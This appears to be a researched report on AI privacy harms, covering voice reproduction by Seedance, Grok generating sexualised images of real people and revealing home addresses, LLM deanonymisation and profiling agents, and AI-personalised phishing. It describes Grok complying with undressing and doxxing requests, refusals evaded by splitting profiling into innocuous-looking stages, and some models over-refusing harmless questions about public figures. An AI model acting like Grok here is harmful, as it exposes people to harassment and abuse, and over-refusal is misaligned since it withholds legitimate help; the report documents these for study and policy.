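ByteDance suspended the function the same day, according to TechNode, a technology news site, and Jimeng's operators announced that they would no longer accept realistic photographs or videos of people as reference material. Jimeng and ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao also began to require users to record their own face and voice in a live check before making a digital double of themselves. The official launch followed on the Thursday with the restrictions in place.

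There are two plausible explanations. Seedance may have memorised Pan. He appears and speaks in many public videos, and a model trained on them would have processed his face and voice together many times. A photograph of him could then be enough for the model to reproduce his voice. Alternatively, the model may have learned a general link between faces and voices from videos of many people, and used it to generate a voice that suited Pan.

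There is a general link between people's faces and their voices. In *Seeing Voices and Hearing Faces* (2018), Nagrani, Albanie and Zisserman trained a network to decide which of two faces belonged to a recorded voice. It did much better than chance, but did worse when the two people were of the same sex, age and nationality. *Speech2Face* (2019), by Oh, Dekel and colleagues, used millions of YouTube clips to train a model to generate a face from a voice. The model produced an average-looking face of roughly the right age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers stressed that it could not recover a particular person's appearance. A face gives some information about the voice that goes with it, through age, sex and perhaps the size of the vocal tract, but very little about accent, rhythm or the habits of a practised presenter.

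Memorisation is therefore the likelier explanation if the voice was as close to Pan's as the reports say. TechNode calls it nearly identical. The office also suggests memorisation, provided the photograph did not show it, because a person's face doesn't reveal what their workplace looks like. But the evidence is one man's demonstration, and none of the reports gives a speaker-similarity score. Pan and his viewers also knew whose voice to expect, which makes it easier to accept a merely suitable voice as his. ByteDance could confirm whether his videos were in the training data, but it has not disclosed what the model was trained on, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

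An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would recruit two groups of people matched for sex, age and accent, one with many hours of public video and one with none. They would photograph everyone against a plain background, have the model generate several clips from each photograph, and compare each generated voice with the person's real voice and with the voices of similar people in the study. A general link between faces and voices would make the generated voices slightly closer to their owners' voices than to those of similar people, by about the same amount in both groups. Memorisation would produce a close match only for the people with public video. Similarity scores for the same speaker and for different speakers are far enough apart for researchers to distinguish a copied voice from one that only suits the face.

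Another check would be to give the model photographs of people who look like Pan. If these also produced his voice, the model would be misidentifying them as Pan and reproducing the voice it had memorised. Only ByteDance can run the most direct test, which is to train a smaller version of the model without his videos and give it the same photograph.

The answer matters for people who are not on video. If Seedance had memorised Pan, a photograph of a private citizen would produce only a generic voice. If it had learned an unusually precise link between faces and voices, a photograph would be enough to approximate anyone's voice, without the few seconds of speech that a cloning system needs.

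ByteDance's restriction covers both possibilities for uploaded photographs, but it does less about people whom the model can depict from a name. Shortly after the release in China, a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six Hollywood studios to demand that ByteDance stop training on their copyrighted material. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) reported that the company paused the global release in March over copyright disputes. ByteDance later added the model to its editing app CapCut, which blocks uploaded pictures containing real faces. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found it unclear whether the same protection applied to customers who used the model through other companies' services.

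### Grok and the undressing of ordinary photographs

The largest known misuse of these abilities needed neither memorisation nor fine-tuning. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the people in them or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that users did this with ordinary photographs people had posted online.

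The episode grew after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

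The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, classified 12,995 images as sexualised in a random sample of 20,000 from a slightly longer period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies a total of about three million sexualised images. This higher estimate includes men and children, and uses a broad definition that covers anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate separates people who objected to the picture from people who, like Musk, were happy with it.

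The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it extrapolates from 101 images. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even 19,000 is a very large number for less than two weeks. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

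The targets included actresses, musicians, influencers and women who appeared to be everyday users of X. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under an altered picture of herself. None of the targets had to be in Grok's training data. The face came from the photograph the user chose, and the model generated a body based on what it had learned from pictures of other people. The result reveals nothing about the woman's actual body, but people who know her can tell who it is meant to show.

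On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts that Reuters also found Grok still making sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. Because the company ran the model on its own servers, it could choose how far to limit this ability.

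Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and India sent X a formal notice, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Findings have taken longer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (2026) examined whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information in this way, so it treated making a fake picture of someone as a use of that person's data. In June, the commissioner concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. The commissioner recommended that X suspend the function until it had proper safeguards, but had no power to compel it, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies rejected the findings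 and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case is still open but now covers only X's duties over illegal content, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding against X. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

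The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, in the week that an EU ban on undressing tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that existing law should have prevented the episode, since it already required X to assess the risks of its services. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the team responsible for preventing serious harm from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025.

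## How well can language models work out who wrote an anonymous text?

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person or to another account. A single recording or photograph can identify someone, but anonymous writers more often reveal who they are through many small facts, such as a city, a job and a taste in films, that together fit only one person. People were deanonymising texts and accounts long before language models existed, and simple arithmetic shows how much information it takes.

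### How many facts it takes

In information theory, a fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the population provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a fact that halves the number of possible people provides one bit. The United States has about 340 million residents, so about 28.3 bits, or log₂(340,000,000), are enough to single out one of them.

A postcode, date of birth and sex together come to about that much. Suppose a woman lives in a postcode with 20,000 residents. The postcode provides about 14 bits, because it rules out all but one in 17,000 Americans. Her date of birth is one of roughly 29,000 in the past 80 years, which gives nearly 15 bits, and her sex gives one more. The total is just under 30 bits, but some residents still share the same details. The 20,000 residents are spread at random over about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so around 29% of them have the same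 combination as someone else in the postcode.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%. Sweeney had demonstrated the risk in the 1990s by matching hospital records without names to a voter list and finding those of William Weld, then the governor of Massachusetts.

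A person's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a programming contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Their method gave more weight to obscure films, which provide more bits of identifying information, and accepted a match only if the best candidate was well ahead of the next. They linked some of the records to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

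Sweeney worked with columns of dates and postcodes, and Narayanan and Shmatikov with columns of ratings. Most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary prose, and until recently a person had to read it to extract that information.

### Inferring facts from prose

Attribute inference means deducing unstated facts about a person, such as age or home city, from what they wrote. Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that language models could do this cheaply and on a large scale. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at around a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The model inferred Melbourne, where some junctions require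 this turn, a right turn made from the left-hand lane.

Inferring that an American lives in Portland, Oregon, provides about nine bits of information. A handful of such facts could add up to 28 bits if they are correct and don't overlap. Learning that a nurse works in a hospital adds very little, because the two facts overlap. Even with 28 bits about an unknown person, somebody still has to find the one person who fits to get a name.

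### An agent that looks for the author

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do both parts of the task. They selected 338 Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, personal websites and anything else that would make the person easy to find with a search. It kept broader details such as universities, interests, local businesses and the names of colleagues.

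An agent with web search then tried to work out who each summary described. It correctly named 226 of the 338, named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no name for the rest. This gave it a precision (the share of its guesses that were right) of 90% and a recall (the share of findable people it correctly named) of 67%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

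The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages on a software careers forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of the forum users wrote about general technical topics without mentioning an employer or a project, so their posts contained little identifying information.

None of these people had been hiding, so the researchers turned to a more realistic case, Anthropic Interviewer, in which an AI system interviewed 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some identifying details removed. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already tried 24 of the transcripts and identified six of the scientists by matching their projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists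 discussed past research, and it named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they had no way to confirm them, and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. Scientists are also easier to identify than most people, because a description of an unusual project leads to a paper with their name on it.

### Matching thousands of accounts

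An agent is hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how its search engine chooses results. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a pipeline with four separate stages and tested it in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

In the extract stage, a language model turns each account's posts into a short biographical summary. The search stage converts the summaries into embeddings and finds the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile. In the reason stage, a cheap model reads these 100 summaries and picks the most likely account or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. The calibrate stage uses the stronger model's stated confidence to decide which matches to accept, and a stricter threshold gives fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

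| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching in the style of the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the improvement at 99% precision came from having a model read and compare the candidates. The last figure is 33.0% in a separate analysis in the same paper, still far above search alone. At 90% precision, the pipeline's recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000.

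The Netflix method was designed for film ratings rather than careers, so Lermen and colleagues also compared the two methods on films. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the site's main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's posts in the main forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts. The pipeline could use only film titles, dates and ratings estimated from the comments. Finding one account among 9,781 takes about 13 bits of information, and a single film rarely provides that much. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had discussed one film in both places, 8.4% for two to four films, 23.2% for five to nine and 48.1% for ten or more. Overall recall was 8.5%, because nearly half the users were in the first group and only 241 were in the last.

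In a third test, they split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart. When each half had at least 100 comments, on any topic rather than only films, the pipeline matched 67% of the halves at 90% precision.

These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Users who publish their LinkedIn page may be freer with personal details than users who hide it, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that the rate of false matches should still hold in real cases, because there is no reason a careful attacker would guess wrong more often about ordinary people. However, precision also depends on how many accounts have a match to find, and in the main tests every account had one.

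### When most accounts have no match

Many people on Hacker News have no LinkedIn profile, and many people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account. An attacker who looks for matches anyway will get some false ones. Lermen and colleagues give the relationship as:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi F+(1-\pi)N}$$

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, *T* is the share that the attacker matches correctly, and *F* is the share that the attacker matches to the wrong person. Among accounts without a match, *N* is the share for which the attacker names somebody.

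Suppose there are 100,000 accounts and an attacker with *T* = 45%, *F* = 0.5% and *N* = 1%. These figures are invented, but *T* and *F* are chosen to resemble the pipeline's results at 99% precision.

| Accounts that have a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 82.6% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 995 | 31.1% |
| 100 | 45 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |

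The attacker's method and its recall are the same in every row. When only one account in a thousand has a match, more than 95% of the method's identifications are wrong.

An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the divided Reddit histories, adding 5,000 accounts that had no match and leaving out the final ranking of matches. They report that recall stayed at about 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

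The test was too small to confirm this result. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the pipeline would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only one false match among the other 999,900. A test with 5,000 unmatched accounts can't measure a rate that low. Even if none of the 5,000 produced a false match, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, or about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones. The researchers present their wider claim, that the method would work where matches are very rare, as a conjecture.

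*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) included people without a match from the start. It tested whether a chatbot company could recognise existing customers from their prompts alone when they used a service that hid who they were. The method compared embeddings of new conversations with old ones, much like the search stage above. When set to wrongly recognise no more than 10% of users who had no history with the company, it recognised at least one conversation from up to about 10% of known users of a general chatbot. For coding assistants the figure was 50% to 75%, although there were only about 30 known users.

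With the general chatbot, the method would be of little use to a company trying to name its anonymous users. If 100 out of 1,000 users were existing customers, it would recognise about ten of them and wrongly identify about 90 of the other 900 as customers. It could still do harm, since a person can suffer from being wrongly named.

### Naming an author without searching

All of these methods compare a text with other writing that the attacker has or can find. A model can sometimes name an author from a new text alone because it trained on that author's published work.

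The journalist Kelsey Piper used to test each new model by giving it about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote them. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the models usually gave flattering wrong answers until 17 April 2026, when she announced that one had succeeded. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column about a television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off the chatbot's memory. She got the same result through Anthropic's programming interface, which carries no personal profile, and a friend got it on his own computer.

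The model could not identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it wrongly named two other members of the group, including Piper herself. People in a social circle tend to write alike, so a model can place someone in the right circle even when it cannot identify them.

Other people soon tested whether Claude could identify them from their writing. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel and from a shorter passage of a eulogy for her mother. The programmer Patrick Stevens, who considers himself one of the most minor people to have written anything on the internet, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude identified him from two paragraphs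 about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had almost never written about.

The evidence from such trials is mixed. Stevens's test succeeded about 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% on the next, and he couldn't explain the drop. When several commenters on *Claude knows who you are* repeated the test, the model named other people instead of them. Some found that personal settings or an approximate location had reached the model even in private mode, which could have helped it guess. One commenter pointed out that if ten people out of a thousand succeeded, only those ten would post about it, and they would claim that anonymity was over. After the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Stevens reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that the new model refused more often and never named him.

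The blogger Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that only well-known writers are exposed. Mills has written online under a real name for more than ten years, yet the model could not identify Mills even from a full post that accidentally included the blog's title. Mills thinks the model recognises a type of writing and names the best-known person who writes that way. This would explain why it gave Piper's name for her friend's messages, but not why it named Stevens, who is not the best-known member of any group.

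### Counting the failures too

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports a large controlled test of how often models can work out who wrote an anonymous text. The researchers removed bylines and similar giveaways from 18,677 texts, gave them one at a time to five models, and asked who had written each. The models had no web search, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing.

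The largest group of texts was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The organisers never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had helped to run the conference, ran the tests on these reviews himself, with approval from an ethics board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, for 5%.

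Conference reviewers are relatively easy to identify, because they publish research papers and a model can tell at once which field they work in. For other writers, the results depended heavily on how much they had published. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of new short stories and novel excerpts by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all 34 by authors with more than 10,000. On Reddit, it gave the right username for 31% of comments of at least 200 words. The figure was 2% for accounts with no other recent activity in the forum and 69% for those with more than 500 posts and comments in a year.

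Mills is therefore right that people who have published little are mostly safe from this kind of recognition, but a person needn't be famous to be exposed: someone who posts every day in a programming forum may be unknown outside it. The Reddit result is also limited, because a username is not a legal name. Recognition would do the most damage if it linked a throwaway account to a main one, but people may write differently on the two.

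Desai and colleagues could predict which people a model would identify by giving it only their names and asking how familiar each one was. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated completely unfamiliar and for 76% of those by people it rated most familiar. More reasoning also helped with less familiar writers. On Reddit accounts that it rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts.

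The models' stated confidence often indicated when their answers were right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct. This sample included many writers unfamiliar to the model, so the 87% figure is a better guide to real use than results from a test in which every account has a match. The figure would be lower for texts from the internet at large, where a smaller share of authors are familiar to the model.

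A model that can recognise a writer can sometimes imitate them too. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. They then tested it on 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments. For 45% of these users, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the intended person. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people.

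### Style or subject

Stevens called his jiu-jitsu test purely a matter of style, but a model can also recognise what an author tends to write about. How much each matters depends on the kind of text. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each of 34 new research papers and asked who worked on that problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. It reached 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it. A paper's subject therefore reveals much about who wrote it. For public peer reviews, by contrast, the title and abstract of the paper under review were enough to identify only 2% of the reviewers, compared with 28% for the review itself.

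Self-citations explain part of this. Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not, but only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained such a citation. The models' own explanations are weak evidence of what they relied on. Piper found that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues had another model check factual claims in the explanations, and it found about 96% of them supported, but a claim about a reviewer can be true without being what led the model to the name.

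Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether authors could be identified from subject matter alone, in an easier setting. They gave an older open model a paper's title and abstract and the names of five possible authors, and it ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, so the researchers' score reflects the test more than human ability. The model's advantage shrank when the other four candidates worked on very similar problems. With the most closely matched candidates, its shortlist averaged 2.8 of the five names and included the true author 51% of the time, no better than choosing that many names at random.

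Prominence made little difference in that study, where the model did about equally well with a paper's most senior and most junior author. That is expected when the model is given candidates, because it chooses among a few names instead of recalling one from memory. Candidate lists help the newest models too. On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, a public list of 3,672 reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55% to 76%.

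### Rewriting and refusing

Writers can disguise their style by having an AI model rewrite the text, but the subject and opinions remain. When Desai and colleagues did this, Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming the writer fell from 41% to about 16% on a set of private peer reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. It fell much less for well-known authors: of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 after. Pham and colleagues likewise found that rewriting prompts gave users very little protection.

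Companies can also train their models to refuse. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the API. Differences like this may explain some of the failed attempts to repeat Piper's test. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop a pipeline like theirs, because each stage looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank.

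## How much can an AI agent find out about a named person?

A profiling agent starts with a person's name and compiles a file on them, whereas deanonymisation starts with a text and works out who wrote it. *Profiling for Pennies* describes one of the most detailed tests of such an agent, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Zhejiang University and ran on consenting participants.

### How the agent works

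The agent starts with a person's full name and main employer or university, which anyone can copy from a conference programme. The language model turns these into search queries. Most results are about other people, so the model scores each result's preview for relevance and for how much the page would add. The agent downloads only the promising pages.

The model then cuts each page down to the passages about the target and checks again that they don't describe someone else with the same name. It compares these passages with its notes and can add a fact, replace an outdated one or delete one that the new evidence contradicts. A vision model examines any pictures. At the end of each round, the language model reviews the whole file, draws conclusions that don't appear on any single page, and lists the gaps to search for next.

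One volunteer had a public account about hobbies, and none of the posts was sensitive on its own. They showed cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, weekends in another city, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. From these the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked by it.

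### The trial with 30 computer scientists

For their main trial, Chen and colleagues recruited 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer-science conference. Three doctoral students compiled profiles of the same people by hand, and human checkers verified the facts from each method.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, no web search | 2.9 | 0% | 14 seconds |
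| GPT-4o, no web search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no web search | 3.3 | 7% | 24 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search and reasoning in its own app | 16.9 | 4% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4o, search and reasoning in its own app | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
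| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The best run used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost less than $3 per person. It produced about 89 correct facts and seven wrong ones for each scientist, while the students found 15 facts and made no mistakes. The "within 10 minutes" in the paper's abstract fits the GPT-4o run but not the Gemini run. With Gemini, the agent saved labour but took slightly longer than the students.

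The files were less intrusive than the number of facts makes them sound. Many of the facts were about publications, awards and links to online profiles, which people in a separate survey rated among the least sensitive personal information. They gave health and finances the highest possible sensitivity rating, and the agent found almost nothing about either. It did find locations and relationships, and at least 80% of those facts were correct. The Gemini run did worse on basic details such as age, sex and ethnicity, where only 59% of its facts were correct.

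### How little came from the weights

The runs without web search show how much the models had memorised about these people. Gemini refused 70% of the requests and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused 97%, so their poor results could be due to refusals rather than a lack of memorised facts. But DeepSeek V3 never refused and GPT-4o refused only 10% of the time, and neither gave any correct facts. The agent's general ability to read and connect pages came from training, but the facts in its files came almost entirely from information it received at run time.

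A score of zero may be slightly too low. The checkers accepted a fact only if it was true and clearly tied to the person, so a vague but correct guess, such as that someone works in computing, may not have counted. Newer models also retain more information about researchers, as the reviewer test by Desai and colleagues showed, and would probably score above zero on well-published scientists.

Most models did poorly with web search alone. Gemini got only 4% of its facts right when it searched and reasoned in Google's own app, but 93% as part of the agent. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Coder scored below 10% with ordinary search. The agent's repeated searching and checking probably explains much of the difference, though the companies' apps may also have used weaker search tools.

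### People outside computer science

Academics are unusually easy to profile because universities and publishers post so much about them online. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the agent, using GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. It took about six minutes per person and found an average of 68 facts. The volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported, while the same model had scored 79% on the computer scientists. The volunteers may have been more lenient than the outside checkers, or able to confirm inferences about their own lives that an outsider could not.

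Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent, and all of them felt they had no control over the sources. But when the researchers helped volunteers use the agent's evidence to file deletion requests, some publishers removed the pages.

Both trials were small and used models from 2025. A similar agent with a late-2026 model could probably find more, provided the model did not refuse the task. Some volunteers saw harm in Paleka and colleagues' dossiers, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the Zhejiang agent.

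### What the models refuse to do

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the system it runs in. None of the models that Chen and colleagues tested with ordinary web search refused to profile the scientists. Gemini's Deep Research mode, which searches at length and writes a report, refused every time, but the same model refused only 3% of the time when it ran as part of the agent.

Chen and colleagues also instructed the agent's models to refuse any task that would help profile a private individual, but this had almost no effect. Only one of the four stages they tested produced any refusals, with GPT-4o declining about 7% of the reasoning tasks. Like the steps in Lermen and colleagues' pipeline, scoring a search result or updating a list of facts looks like ordinary office work. Planting misleading text on one's own web pages would also offer little protection, since it disrupted the agent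 in less than 1% of attempts.

Refusals work better against someone who just asks a chatbot for an address, but not every company trains its chatbot to refuse. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025), Harrison Dupré reported giving Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. (Doxxing means revealing someone's private details, often so that others can harass them.) Grok gave the correct current home address for ten of them and a former address for seven, and refused outright only once. It often added phone numbers and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, which could lead a stalker to the wrong person's home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

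The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the episode as an actual harm rather than a potential one. Grok made the addresses easier to find and combined them with other details, but it did not uncover anything secret. Sherman (2026) notes in *Dear Chatbots*, a commentary for the American privacy group EPIC, that Grok attributed at least some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information.

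Sherman then asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test because the request didn't name anyone. When Sherman asked where else to look, ChatGPT described the kinds of places that hold addresses, and Gemini named specific services.

ChatGPT does not always withhold addresses either. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting a former address and an old phone number from it. The reporter points out that phone books once gave this information for nearly everyone in an American city. But a phone book covered only one area and didn't list a person's relatives, workplace or previous homes.

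Some models now refuse harmless questions too. *ToolSmith* (2026) found that GPT-5 declined to answer questions about real people even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. As a result, it scored lower than a much smaller open model on some tests. A refusal can also reveal a lot about the person. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which tested 12 models instructed not to identify anyone, has a category for answers that withhold the name but describe the person's identifying attributes.

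### Whether a profile makes fraud easier

A fraudster can use a profile for spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. An AI system researched each recipient and wrote the email. 54% of the people who received these emails clicked the link, compared with 12% for an ordinary scam email. The system's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people it profiled, and the models never refused to do this research.

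The human experts' email also got 54%, but they sent the same offer of a research collaboration to their whole group of about 25 instead of researching each target. The system's individual research therefore brought no measurable advantage over one well-chosen message, although groups this small could hide a large difference. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

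*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run during security training at a German university. Web searches turned up public information for 4,010 of 7,741 email addresses. Small open models used this information to write personalised emails to 3,310 people, at about three cents each. Around 10% of the recipients clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic email.

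Czybik and colleagues describe this as almost three times the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, gives 2.4 times. The figure depends on whether personalised emails are compared with the generic email written by AI or the one written by a person. Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information. Among staff with public information, about 7% clicked on the AI-written generic email and 5% on the human-written one. These rates come from only about 300 people per email, but they suggest that personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2.

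More information did not make the emails more effective. About 12% of staff with small or medium amounts of public information clicked on a personalised email, but only 6% of those with the most did, only slightly more than the share who clicked on generic emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when they had longer profiles. A human researcher with access to the same information spent seven minutes on each person and got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. The weak point was therefore how the models used the information, and stronger models may well do better.

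The trial measured clicks rather than stolen passwords or money. Its click rates are probably lower than a real attacker would get, because the university had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise.

### Documented misuse

There is much less evidence that people do use AI to profile real victims than that they could. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to build profiles of victims from browser data stolen by malware. That October, OpenAI described a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account critical of that government. OpenAI said the model returned only public information.

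*Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, describes new tools that automatically connect leaked records, accounts, addresses and locations, so a harasser needs little more than a name. Leaked and stolen records are not public data, so rules on scraping public pages would do little to prevent this kind of profiling.

This evidence doesn't show how common the misuse is. AI companies report only what they detect and choose to publish, and they cannot see what people do with open models run on personal computers. Victims also rarely learn how someone found their address.

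### What people think of being profiled

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people recruited through university mailing lists and academic networks. (The gender percentages they give fit 55 people rather than 60.) The survey described a stranger learning about someone in six settings, including dating, online gaming and the workplace. In every setting, respondents rated facts inferred from one source as more invasive than plainly stated facts, and conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive still.

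The same people disagreed about whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data is invading their privacy. Their answers covered the whole scale, from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". A person can dislike what a stranger ends up knowing and still think that anyone may read a public page.

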